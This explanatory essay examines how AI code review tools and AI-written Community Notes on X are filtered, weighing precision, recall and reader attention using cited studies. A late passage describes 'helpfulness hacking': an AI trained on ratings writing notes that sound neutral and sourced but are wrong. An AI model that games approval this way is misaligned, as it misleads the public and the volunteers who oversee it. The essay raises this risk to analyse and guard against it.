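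A useful comment saves 15 minutes and a useless one wastes one minute, so a batch of 16 comments breaks even if only one is useful. A tool could be wrong 14 times out of 15 and still save time overall.

The break-even point depends on how long a useless comment takes to dismiss. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), five experienced developers checked a tool's comments together, taking about six minutes per set of changes. If dismissing one useless comment took all six minutes, the break-even point would rise from 6% to 29%.

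### Why teams demand far more

The calculation assumes that developers read every comment. But when Sun, Xu and colleagues built a review tool for the Chinese technology company ByteDance (*BITSAI-CR*, 2025), they found that developers who faced many comments tended to ignore them all, because they didn't want to take the time to separate the good from the bad. The researchers compare this to alert fatigue, in which people who get too many alarms stop responding to any of them.

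An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A strict filter and a loose one handle the same code.

| | Strict filter | Loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| Comments shown | 20 | 160 |
| Useful comments | 15 | 25 |
| Precision | 75% | 16% |
| Time saved if developers read everything | 220 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Time saved if they read only a third of the loose filter's comments | 220 minutes | 80 minutes |

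The loose filter shows 140 more comments, of which 10 (7%) are useful. That is just above the break-even point, so the loose filter comes out 20 minutes ahead if developers read everything. It falls behind if they read fewer than 11 in 12 of its comments. The harm from a useless comment therefore includes the useful comments that people skip because of it.

Bad comments can also put people off the tool itself. Lu and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 50 senior reviewers at a large technology company and report the view that "even one false positive can erode trust". This is an opinion, and the researchers acknowledge that they ran no formal user study. Experience at ByteDance suggests that many developers are more forgiving. About 48% of the tool's users were still using it after eight weeks, although about a quarter of its comments were wrong even in its best week.

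### Generating comments, then filtering them

ByteDance's tool, BitsAI-CR, first splits the changes into sections and adds the surrounding code. A language model trained on 219 review rules then looks for problems and writes comments. A second model checks each comment and keeps or discards it. Finally, the system groups near-duplicate comments and keeps one from each group.

The second model was necessary because the first one often reported problems that didn't exist. In one case it recommended removing an underscore from a variable name that had none. More training didn't fix this, so Sun and colleagues trained a separate filter, mainly on comments from daily use that people had labelled right or wrong.

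The tool's precision was about 25% in the first three weeks, before the team introduced the rules and the filter. It later peaked at 75%, while the first model's comments reached about 63% without the filter. In a test on 1,397 pieces of code, the filter raised precision from 57% to 66% but also discarded some good comments, which lowered recall from 46% to 40%. A language model judged which comments were correct in that test, so these figures are less reliable than ones based on human labels would be.

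The choice of filter shows how much weight the team gave to attention. The researchers tested several versions on 400 comments, about half of them good. One version gave only a yes or no. Another gave its verdict and then an explanation, which the system could skip to save time. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Filter | Good comments kept | Bad comments kept | Time per comment |
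|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 155 | 90 | 1.7 seconds |
| Verdict, then explanation | 138 | 41 | 1.7 seconds |

ByteDance chose the second version, which gave up 17 good comments to avoid 49 bad ones. If a good comment saves 15 minutes and a bad one wastes one minute, this was a poor trade, because it lost 255 minutes to save 49. The choice makes sense only if each bad comment wastes more than about five minutes. A third version, which reasoned before deciding, kept a larger share of the good comments but took 31 seconds per comment.

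### When developers change the flagged lines

A correct comment can still be useless. BitsAI-CR once flagged an unexplained number, 100, in a developer's code. Coding standards discourage such numbers, so the comment was correct, but the developer gave it a "dislike". In a survey of 137 users, 12.4% complained about correct but unnecessary comments, slightly more than the 10.9% who complained about incorrect ones.

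Sun and colleagues therefore also measure what developers do after reading a comment:

Outdated Rate = comments whose flagged lines later changed / comments that developers saw

A comment counts as outdated if any line in the section it refers to changes in a later version of the code. The measure needs no human labels, so the team can track it every week for every rule. For code written in Go, the outdated rate stayed around 15% for ten weeks, even as precision improved, then rose to 26.7% by week 18. For comments by human reviewers at ByteDance, it was between 35% and 46%.

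The rate can overstate or understate how often comments lead to fixes. A developer may rewrite a function for an unrelated reason, and the comment still counts as a success. A comment on 40 lines is also more likely to count as a success than a comment on one line. If a developer fixes the problem in a different file, the comment counts as a failure. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the rate doesn't prove that a comment caused the change. A better test would hide a random half of the comments and compare how often the flagged lines changed with and without them. If 20% of the lines would have changed anyway, a rate of 26.7% would mean that only about one comment in 15 made a difference.

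The rise after week 14 also came while the team was removing rules that performed poorly. Suppose half of a tool's comments have an Outdated Rate of 30% and the other half 10%, for an average of 20%. Dropping the second half raises the average to 30%, although none of the remaining comments has improved.

Whether this helps users depends on what the tool stops reporting. The rates differ widely between kinds of problem.

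| Problem | Share of comments | Outdated Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in data formats and conversions | 1.3% | 41.4% |
| Spelling mistakes | 8.0% | 31.5% |
| Possible use of missing data (null pointers) | 22.8% | 27.6% |
| Unexplained numbers or text | 20.6% | 18.9% |
| Errors in the program's logic or business rules | 3.5% | 18.9% |
| Openings for SQL injection | 0.08% | 11.5% |

Developers changed the flagged lines more often after comments about spelling than after comments about faulty logic, perhaps because a spelling mistake takes seconds to correct. SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database, has one of the lowest rates, at 11.5%. The number of cases is tiny (the rate would fit three out of 26), so the true rate could be much higher. The team's guideline for judging a rule is an Outdated Rate (the share of flagged lines that developers later change) of around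 25% and a precision of around 65% over 14 days. Applying the 25% threshold mechanically would keep the spelling rule and drop the SQL injection rule.

### What developers tell the tool

Written replies show why developers reject a comment. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), Lin, Liang and colleagues collected 31,073 comments from 239 public projects, all made by the review tool CodeRabbit and all with at least one reply. Researchers labelled 297 by hand, and the language model GPT-5.1 labelled the rest.

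| Developer's response | Share of comments with a reply |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment | 36.4% |
| Asked other people about it | 7.3% |
| Rejected it because the problem didn't exist | 24.4% |
| Rejected it because the code was a deliberate compromise | 13.3% |
| Rejected it as a matter of taste | 10.3% |
| Rejected it as outside the purpose of the change | 5.7% |
| Rejected it because someone had already dealt with the problem | 2.6% |

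Precision is 44% if only accepted and discussed comments count as useful, and 67% if valid but unwanted comments also count. For example, one developer turned down a valid suggestion to handle errors because the program was still a prototype.

Both figures are far above 1 in 16, but they cover only comments that someone answered. CodeRabbit wrote 332,693 comments in these projects, and more than 90% received no reply. Some developers may have fixed the problem without replying, and others may never have read the comment. Developers could have accepted between 3% and 94% of all comments, depending on what happened to the unanswered ones.

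Lin and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict a rejection before anyone saw the comment. The positive verdict here is "developers will reject this", so a false positive is a wanted comment that the filter would hide. The best predictor was a small language model trained on earlier replies. Its precision was 68% and its recall 87%. Researchers often combine the two figures in an F1 score:

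F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives an F1 of 76%, about four points higher than a program that predicted rejection every time. At a rejection rate of 56.3%, that program would have 56.3% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 72%. GPT-5.1, without training on the replies, scored no more than 24%, mostly because it predicted very few rejections.

Suppose a company used the best predictor to filter 1,000 comments, of which developers would reject 563.

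| | No filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted comments shown | 437 | about 207 |
| Unwanted comments shown | 563 | about 73 |
| Precision | 44% | 74% |
| Time saved if developers read everything | about 100 hours | about 50 hours |

The filter removes most of the unwanted comments but also more than half of the wanted ones. If each wanted comment saves 15 minutes and each unwanted one wastes one minute, the filter would halve the tool's benefit. It would be worthwhile only if developers read fewer than about half of the comments without it, and went back to reading every comment shown once it was in place. Hiding only the comments most likely to be rejected might remove fewer wanted ones.

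### How the weight on each mistake reorders the tools

*CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 review tools on public GitHub projects. A language model listed each tool's suggestions and the problems that developers addressed afterwards, then matched the two lists. Precision is the share of a tool's suggestions that match something the developer did, and recall is the share of addressed problems that the tool had raised. This test is stricter than the Outdated Rate because a change to the same line counts only if it addresses the same concern.

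The researchers let users choose how much weight to give each measure:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The Fβ score with β = 1 is the F1 score. A β of 2 gives more weight to recall, and a β of 0.5 gives more to precision. These were the top five tools between 21 March and 20 April 2026.

| Rank | By precision | By F1 | By recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cubic, 75.5% | Cubic, 57.6% | CodeRabbit, 49.9% |
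| 2 | Greptile, 72.6% | Qodo, 53.0% | Qodo, 47.2% |
| 3 | Cursor, 68.6% | Gemini, 52.8% | Cubic, 46.6% |
| 4 | Graphite, 68.3% | CodeRabbit, 52.3% | Sourcery, 46.4% |
| 5 | ChatGPT Codex, 66.1% | Claude, 51.9% | Claude, 46.0% |

Greptile ranked second for precision but wasn't in the top five for F1 or recall. Across these three measures and two others, ten of the 15 tools ranked in the top five at least once. With β = 2, CodeRabbit overtook Cubic, but only by 0.3 percentage points, too small a gap to mean much.

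A team can make the same choice by counting minutes saved and wasted instead of setting β. CodeRabbit's scores imply a precision of about 55%. For every 100 problems that developers fix, it would raise about 50 and make 41 useless comments, while Cubic would raise about 47 and make 15 useless comments. If a useful comment saves 15 minutes, CodeRabbit saves more time overall as long as each useless comment wastes less than about two minutes. Above that, Cubic saves more. The estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over many sets of changes and the tools did not review the same code.

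To compare the tools on equal terms, Zhang and colleagues also ran them on the same 50 sets of changes, for which experts had listed the problems. For the 11 tools in both tests, the two rankings by precision were similar (rank correlation 0.69), but the rankings by F1 were unrelated (−0.05). One reason is that developers fix only what matters to them at the time, while experts list everything they notice, so what counts as a miss differs between the two tests. Buyers can therefore trust a claim about precision more than one about overall quality.

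The main test has other weaknesses. It counts every ignored suggestion as useless, even if the developer agreed with it but was short of time. It also leaves out changes with no human activity after the tool's review, which were more than half of the total. The researchers did check the scores against human judgement. Experts thought 61% of 150 comments identified real problems, and tools with higher automatic precision tended to do better with the experts too. Two of the researchers work for Greptile and Augment, companies whose tools are in the comparison.

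Developers' reactions can also help train a reviewer. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model on data showing which suggestions developers had acted on, but reversed the labels for the second copy. The first copy's F1 score was six to nine points higher, so the reactions, though noisy, contain something a model can learn.

### Filters for code completion

A code completion tool suggests the next few words or lines while the programmer types. The programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to dismiss it, often within a second. A useless suggestion wastes much less time than a useless review comment, but a useful one also saves less. If a useful suggestion saves ten seconds and a useless one wastes two, the break-even point is 2/12, or one in six. That is higher than for review comments, even though each mistake wastes far less time, because the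 break-even point depends only on the ratio of time wasted to time saved.

The tool gets a reaction to every suggestion it shows, so developers can easily train a filter to predict acceptance. But acceptance is an imperfect measure of value, and a filter that maximises it can favour short, obvious suggestions. Here are two suggestions with invented numbers.

| Suggestion | Chance of acceptance | Saved if accepted | Wasted if dismissed | Average gain |
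|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rest of a variable name | 90% | 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.85 seconds |
| A ten-line function | 30% | 60 seconds | 5 seconds | 14.5 seconds |

A filter that requires a 50% chance of acceptance shows the variable name and hides the function, although the function is worth 17 times as much on average. The two need different thresholds, because showing the name breaks even at a 33% chance of acceptance and showing the function breaks even at about 8%. The filter would have to estimate how much time each suggestion saves as well as how likely the programmer is to accept it.

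A company can also raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. If programmers accept 30 of 100 suggestions, the rate is 30%. If the filter hides 80 and programmers accept 15 of the remaining 20, the rate rises to 75%, but they get half as many useful suggestions. The amount of accepted text still in the program an hour later would be a better measure. Long suggestions would count for more, and those that programmers accept and then delete would count for less.

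Programmers can't react to suggestions that the filter hides, but when little is at stake, developers can show them a random sample of those suggestions. If the filter hides 500 suggestions a day from a programmer, showing 1% of them adds five brief distractions. A company that did the same with a filter for weapons instructions would give out some of the answers it was trying to block.

### The exception of a missed security flaw

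The case for a strict filter assumes that missing a comment does little harm, which isn't true when the comment identifies a serious flaw. Suppose a security flaw would take 200 hours, or 12,000 minutes, to repair after an attack. If a useless comment wastes one minute, a warning is worth showing even if it has only about a 1 in 12,000 chance of being right. But nobody would read thousands of false warnings to find one real flaw, so a threshold that low would fail in practice.

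Lu and colleagues measured how many serious faults a code review tool misses when its comments are strictly filtered. They worked with the Chinese video company Kuaishou, where 30% of the most expensive incidents in 2022, with losses above $350,000, came from simple faults that reviewers had missed. They ran their tool on the code changes that had introduced 45 past faults, all of which had cost the company money and 31 of which were security errors. In a final check, a language model could discard the tool's comments before anyone saw them.

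| Model | Final check | Faults found, out of 45 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger (405 billion parameters) | No | 14 | 88% |
| Larger | Yes | 9 | 75% |
| Smaller (70 billion parameters) | No | 9 | 84% |
| Smaller | Yes | 1 | 37% |

The false alarm rate is the share of comments that didn't concern the known fault, averaged over the sets of changes. It is a false discovery rate, not a false positive rate. With the final check, the smaller model had the lowest false alarm rate in the table but found only one of the 45 costly faults, so a manager who looked only at false alarms would choose that version. The model must have made no comments on most of the changes, because if it missed the fault in a change, any comments on that change would give a false alarm rate of 100%.

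The rates also overstate how many comments were useless, as the researchers acknowledge, because a comment about a different real problem counts as a false alarm. All the code was in C++, and with only 45 faults, the differences between versions are uncertain. Still, the final check discarded five of the 14 faults the larger model had found. If missing each of those faults wasted even 100 hours, the check would have had to save 500 hours of reading to be worth it.

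An automated code reviewer can reduce false alarms without a stricter threshold by looking only for flaws that the code could contain. *iCodeReviewer* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a security reviewer that does this. Experienced developers wrote a separate set of instructions for each kind of flaw. The system first analyses the code's structure, then gives the language model only the relevant instructions. For example, it doesn't look for memory leaks in code that never reserves memory.

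The researchers illustrate the difference with a short program that had three confirmed flaws. When they gave the language model Qwen-2.5 a full list of possible flaws, it recognised two of the three kinds but also reported two that weren't there. One of the false reports described a way for attackers to run commands on the computer, although the program never issued such commands. The new system found all three flaws and reported no others. This is a single example, which the researchers chose to explain their method.

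On a larger set of past code, the system's F1 score for identifying security flaws was 64%. If its precision and recall were about equal, it would miss more than a third of the flaws. Developers accepted up to 84% of its comments in daily use, but their reactions would do little to reveal those misses. Peng and colleagues cite research in which only about 1% of review comments on open-source code concerned security, so a filter trained on ordinary reviews would have very few examples of the comments that are most harmful to hide.

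## What has Community Notes shown about AI-written text judged by people?

Community Notes, X's system of volunteer-rated corrections, publishes its notes, ratings and scoring code, while companies that make chatbots and code reviewers keep most of their filtering data private. AI systems have written some of the notes since September 2025, so outsiders can study how tens of thousands of people judge AI-written text.

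The volunteers' ratings work as an acceptance test, and notes that pass are shown to the public. A false negative is a useful note that never appears, which leaves readers no worse off than without the system. A false positive is a misleading note that everyone sees, and it can discredit a true post. The stakes are higher than in most code review and lower than with weapons instructions. One study cited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* found that reposts of misleading posts fell by 46% once a note appeared, and a wrong note might do similar damage to an accurate post.

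Even a note that isn't approved can do harm, because volunteers see it before the public does. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note on a news clip of a large protest in Boston, wrongly claiming that the video was from 2017 when it was from that month. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), the note never got the approval it needed, but people spread screenshots of it, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that has since been deleted.

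### From a flagged post to a public note

Suppose someone posts a video of a flood in Brazil from three years ago and claims it shows last night's flood in Valencia. AI writers find such posts through feeds that the platform builds from users' reactions. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day, each with several requests for a note. The largest has about 24,000 a day, and a post needs only one weaker sign of doubt to be included, such as a user asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true.

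The biggest AI writer on the platform is the Community Writer, which X's own Community Notes team built. It would handle the flood video like this:

1. A model predicts whether the post will earn a helpful note from anyone, based on its text, its views, its author's history and similar clues. The writer drops posts with low scores, except in the smallest feed, where it considers them all.
2. Two language models research the post. One is a standard version of Grok, and the other is a version with extra training on Community Notes data. Each writes up to three drafts, or declines if the post needs no note or there are no good sources.
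3. A small scoring model picks the best draft from each. It has learned from past ratings to predict whether people will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion.
4. Three more models can reject the remaining drafts. One predicts whether volunteers will find the note helpful. Another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. The third checks screenshots of the post and the sources, and for the flood video it requires a source that contains exactly the same footage.
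5. If drafts from both language models pass, the writer submits the one from the specially trained model. On a random tenth of posts it may submit both.
6. Volunteers rate the note. Once it has three ratings, a deletion model checks every minute whether the note is likely to fail, and if so the writer removes it.
7. X displays the note if it wins enough approval from people who usually disagree, as measured by the bridging algorithm. This generally takes at least ten ratings.

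The system ranks candidates only in step 3 and filters them in the other steps. With at most three drafts to choose from, the scoring model is unlikely to pick a rare draft that it badly overrates. The writer also rejects drafts more readily on the larger feeds, where fewer users have asked for the notes, so the base rate of success is lower.

*World's First AI Community Note*, by nathanpmyoung, describes the bot that wrote the first AI note to win approval. One model searched the web, and another drafted the note and checked that the linked page supported it. Early versions produced too many poor notes, so the developer added filters for sarcastic posts, trivial corrections, and notes claiming that something hadn't happened. The bot tended to write this last kind after seeing only a small sample of search results, and finding no report of an event in a short search is weak evidence that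 it didn't happen.

### Entry checks and quotas

A new AI writer must pass three checks on 50 trial notes before volunteers rate any of its work. At least 95% of the notes need working links, and at least 98% must pass an abuse detector. The small scoring model from step 3 then compares the notes with past notes that volunteers found helpful. At least 30% of the trial notes must score above the lowest-scoring fifth of those past notes, and at most 30% may score below the lowest-scoring twentieth.

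These checks are lenient, and a working link doesn't mean the page supports the note. Of 65 accounts that began the process, 32 went on to publish. Only five failed the scoring model's check. Most of the others that didn't publish either never submitted 50 notes or passed and then published nothing.

The daily quota is much stricter. It depends on the hit rate, which in Community Notes means the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by the total.

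| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus unhelpful notes per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 100 |

An AI writer that doubles its hit rate from 10% to 20% can publish ten times as many notes. Human notes have a hit rate of about 1.4% when counted in a similar way, and an AI writer with that record could publish about five notes a day. Other rules lower the limit when a writer suddenly starts failing. For example, the limit drops to two notes a day if volunteers rejected eight of the writer's last ten decided notes.

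The quota protects volunteers from large numbers of poor notes, but it rewards writers for avoiding difficult subjects. A writer whose hit rate falls from 20% to 15% because it takes on harder posts has its quota cut from 500 notes a day to 200. Divisive subjects are harder because a note needs approval from both sides. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the US think tank R Street, Purnell (2026) found that 13.2% of AI notes about war and conflict reached the public, compared with 18.0% of all AI notes.

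### What the filters gain and lose

The platform's team measured the Community Writer's results from 2 to 29 June 2026 and published them that September. The Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X displayed, but used 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Per displayed note, it needed about a quarter as many ratings as all other writers combined, human and AI. Part of this difference comes from deleting failing notes early.

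The six researchers who report these results all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which also built the Community Writer. They released the writer's code and kept its design fixed during the four weeks so that the results describe a single version. But they compare it with other AI writers only as a group, without adjusting for the different feeds those writers use.

Most posts never get as far as the volunteers. This is what happened to the posts in the largest feed during the four weeks:

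| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed the first filter | 116,649 |
| Got at least one draft | 76,787 |
| Got a submitted note | 8,981 |
| Got a displayed note | 946 |

The first filter passed 17.1% of the posts in the feed. To estimate how many posts deserving a note it removed, the team looked at posts on which X had displayed a human-written note. The feed contained 73.4% of those posts before filtering and 55.8% afterwards, so the filter removed 24% of the ones that had been in the feed, compared with 83% of all posts.

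That may be a good trade, since each pointless note takes up volunteers' time. But the measure covers only posts that also got a helpful human note, so readers still saw a correction. The filter does more harm when it drops a misleading post that no human corrects, and nobody can count those cases from the published notes.

When the team tests this filter, it counts a dropped post as a positive, so a false positive is a post that the filter dropped even though it deserved a note.

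### Why two studies seem to disagree

Purnell studied all the notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, 31,464 by AI accounts and 392,451 by people. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer and ran it for three months. X displayed 13.07% of its 1,614 notes, but 18.02% of 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

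A note has to get a verdict before it can get a favourable one, so the share of notes displayed is the product of two other shares:

share displayed = share that get a verdict × share of verdicts that are "helpful"

Separating them explains much of the conflict. The figures for Li and Bakker's verdicts are calculated from their published rates.

| | AI notes, Purnell | Human notes, Purnell | AI notes, Li and Bakker | Human notes, Li and Bakker |
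|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got a verdict | 20.3% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 22.1% |
| Verdict was "helpful" | 88.8% | 68.5% | 92.1% | 81.4% |
| Displayed, out of all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% | 13.1% | 18.0% |

In both studies, among notes that got a verdict, AI notes were more likely than human notes to get a favorable one. The results conflict only on how many notes got a verdict.

The choice of posts probably explains why human notes did twice as well in Li and Bakker's study as in Purnell's figures. Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts that users had flagged and that their AI writer had also judged worth correcting. Purnell counted every human note, including notes on posts that few people saw. About 18% of the human notes Purnell counted classified the post as not misleading, which AI writers can't do. Some of the AI lead in Purnell's figures therefore comes from AI writers working on more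 suitable posts rather than writing better notes.

Li and Bakker's AI writer was at a disadvantage because it could respond only after enough users had flagged a post, while people could write at any time. On posts with both AI and human notes, 66% of the human notes came first. Later notes get fewer ratings, and the AI notes had a median of 22, compared with 51 for the human notes. Shrinkage lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

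To allow for this, Li and Bakker compared notes written within an hour of each other on the same post. The difference almost disappeared: X displayed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones. Only 190 AI notes qualified, so a modest difference in either direction is still possible. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the figures were 27.9% and 27.0%. That comparison is less convincing because displayed notes have more readers and so probably collect more ratings.

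Results also depend on how good the AI writer is. Purnell's figures are averages across 24 AI accounts. X displayed 23.5% of the notes from the most productive account, while two others had more than half of their decided notes rejected. Li and Bakker's results come from a single AI writer, which used models current in late 2025.

### What individual raters preferred

Li and Bakker also compared individual ratings, which depend less on when a note appeared. AI notes did better in every political group.

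| Raters | Average share of "helpful" ratings, AI notes | Average share of "helpful" ratings, human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Different people rated the two kinds of note, though, and the lead was smaller when the same person rated both on the same post. People gave both notes equal ratings in 71% of those comparisons and rated the AI note higher in 54.4% of the rest. When every post counted equally, the AI note had the higher overall score on the platform in 46.4% of comparisons. On the same posts, people seem to like AI notes about as much as human ones, and perhaps a little more.

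The share of verdicts that are "helpful" can also make a writer look better than it is. Suppose 20 of a writer's notes would be judged helpful and ten unhelpful, a success rate of 67%. If the writer deletes eight of the ten failing notes before they get a verdict, the rate rises to 91%, even though none of its notes have improved.

Notes that only one political side likes are often missing from this measure too. As Purnell explains, they can stay undecided even after dozens of ratings, so a writer can have an excellent record among decided notes while many of its notes on divisive subjects remain undecided.

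### Are the helpful notes accurate?

All these figures measure approval. The main evidence on accuracy is a study by Allen and colleagues, which the platform's team cites. It found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But it came out in May 2024, 16 months before the first AI writer joined, and it covers one subject on which good medical sources are easy to find. Nobody knows whether the same rate applies to the Community Writer. If it does, about 110 of the roughly 3,600 posts on which X displayed the Community Writer's notes in June 2026 had a note with some inaccuracy.

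Newer evidence on accuracy is indirect. Volunteers who dislike a note can say why, and in both Purnell's data and Li and Bakker's, they called AI notes "incorrect" about as often as human notes. Li and Bakker also found that their AI writer cited more reliable outlets, averaging 3.5 out of 5 for factual reporting, compared with 3.2 for those in human notes. These results are reassuring, but volunteers can report only the errors they notice, and a note can misrepresent a reliable source.

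The errors CJR found were easy to spot. One AI note placed an event in September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended", and another called the sitting president a private citizen. Volunteers kept both notes from the public. A wrong vaccine statistic with a link to a real medical report would be much harder to catch, because a volunteer would have to open the report and find the right table.

Raters also reject some AI notes that are accurate but unnecessary. Purnell describes a note that correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. "Note not needed" was the most common reason for rating AI notes unhelpful, at 50.6%, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer also sometimes took jokes and opinions literally.

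*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda partly written by X staff, warns of a more serious gap between approval and accuracy, which it calls "helpfulness hacking". An AI system that learns to win good ratings may become very good at writing notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. This is a realistic concern for the Community Writer, because its specially trained model learned from what people had found helpful, and most of the later filters also predict approval. Only the screenshot check specifically tests whether the sources fit the note, and it applies only to posts with images or video.

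In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, training a model for human approval made people accept more wrong answers, which suggests that the risk is real. The experiment doesn't show that this has happened on X, where volunteers can look up sources and a note must convince people on both sides. Specialists could find out by checking a random sample of displayed AI notes alongside human notes on similar subjects, without knowing who wrote each note.

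Li and colleagues suggest helping volunteers find errors by having one AI system criticise a note while another defends it. This could save a volunteer from investigating every claim from scratch. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that these systems could make the same mistakes as the note's writer. If all of them rely on the same wrong news report, the debate won't reveal the error.

### Whether volunteers can keep up

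AI systems can produce far more notes than people have time to judge. Purnell calculates that AI writers have so far needed about 304 ratings for each displayed note, compared with 908 for human writers, probably partly because they choose different posts. Rating AI notes still took volunteers an estimated 43,100 hours in seven months, assuming a minute and a half per rating. They spent about 6,900 of those hours on notes they rated unnecessary.

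Purnell also estimates that X would display 6,193 more AI notes if volunteers gave enough ratings to 7,040 that had received too few. The estimate assumes these notes are as good as the ones with verdicts. They may well be worse, since volunteers choose what to rate and may skip a note because the post doesn't seem to need one.

In Collaborative Notes, a feature X introduced in February 2026, a shortage of ratings can hold back notes that are improving. Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. On average, the last version had a higher helpfulness score than the first, and notes with more revisions improved more. The highest-scoring version also beat the first, but that is weaker evidence because the highest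 of several noisy scores is partly luck.

Despite these improvements, few of the notes reached the public.

| Kind of note | Displayed | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | 1.8% | 5 |
| Written by AI alone | 14.1% | 12 |
| Written by people alone | 9.0% | 23 |

A note generally needs ten ratings to be displayed, so half of the collaborative notes had little chance. Each revision also counts as a new note, and only 41% of the people who rated the first version also rated the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings forward, using ratings from people who rated both versions to estimate how the other raters' opinions would have changed.

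The volunteers who worked on collaborative notes were more experienced and more politically divided than those who rated other notes. Almost half of their suggestions contained nothing anyone could check, and about 5% objected to the use of AI. Suggestions from the most partisan volunteers led to smaller improvements, though this result comes from only 285 revisions. Collaborative notes may still be useful where nobody else is writing, since 76.5% of the posts had no other kind of note. But those posts may have lacked other notes because they were harder to correct or had fewer readers, which would partly explain the low display rate.

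Li and colleagues propose two ways to get more from each rating. The platform could group near-identical notes and ask volunteers to judge only a few distinct ones. It could also reuse an approved note when the same claim appears again. If the flood video turned up in 100 posts, ten ratings could be enough for all of them, instead of 1,000. But a false positive would be copied too, so one misleading note could appear under 100 posts.

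### When a few AI writers dominate

In November 2025, CJR reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes that the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to the news site Indicator. By June, the Community Writer alone wrote 52%. It runs several accounts, so there may be fewer independent AI operators than AI accounts.

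X maintains that this doesn't matter much as long as people decide which notes appear. Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers" and pointed to the growing number on display. Volunteers can reject biased notes, but they can only rate notes that exist. If the dominant writer's first filter tends to drop posts in a certain language or on a certain subject, those posts will go uncorrected unless someone else notices them.

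Human writers are the main safeguard against such gaps. In June 2026, 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no proposed note from any AI writer. Another 42% had notes only from AI. The platform's team takes the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note, found it good enough and didn't write their own. That is probably true of some people, but others may never have seen the post, or may have stopped writing notes because an AI system usually wrote one first.

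Li and colleagues list that loss of motivation among the risks, and they warn that notes may all start to sound alike as AI writers settle on the blandest style that both sides accept. Purnell's data showed no sign of people leaving, as they wrote about 60,000 notes in September 2025 and 69,000 in February 2026. But AI systems wrote only about a tenth of new notes that February, so the figures are weak evidence of what human writers will do now that AI writes more than half of the notes the public sees. If many of them give up, fewer people will be there to step in when the main AI writer breaks down or keeps making the same mistake.
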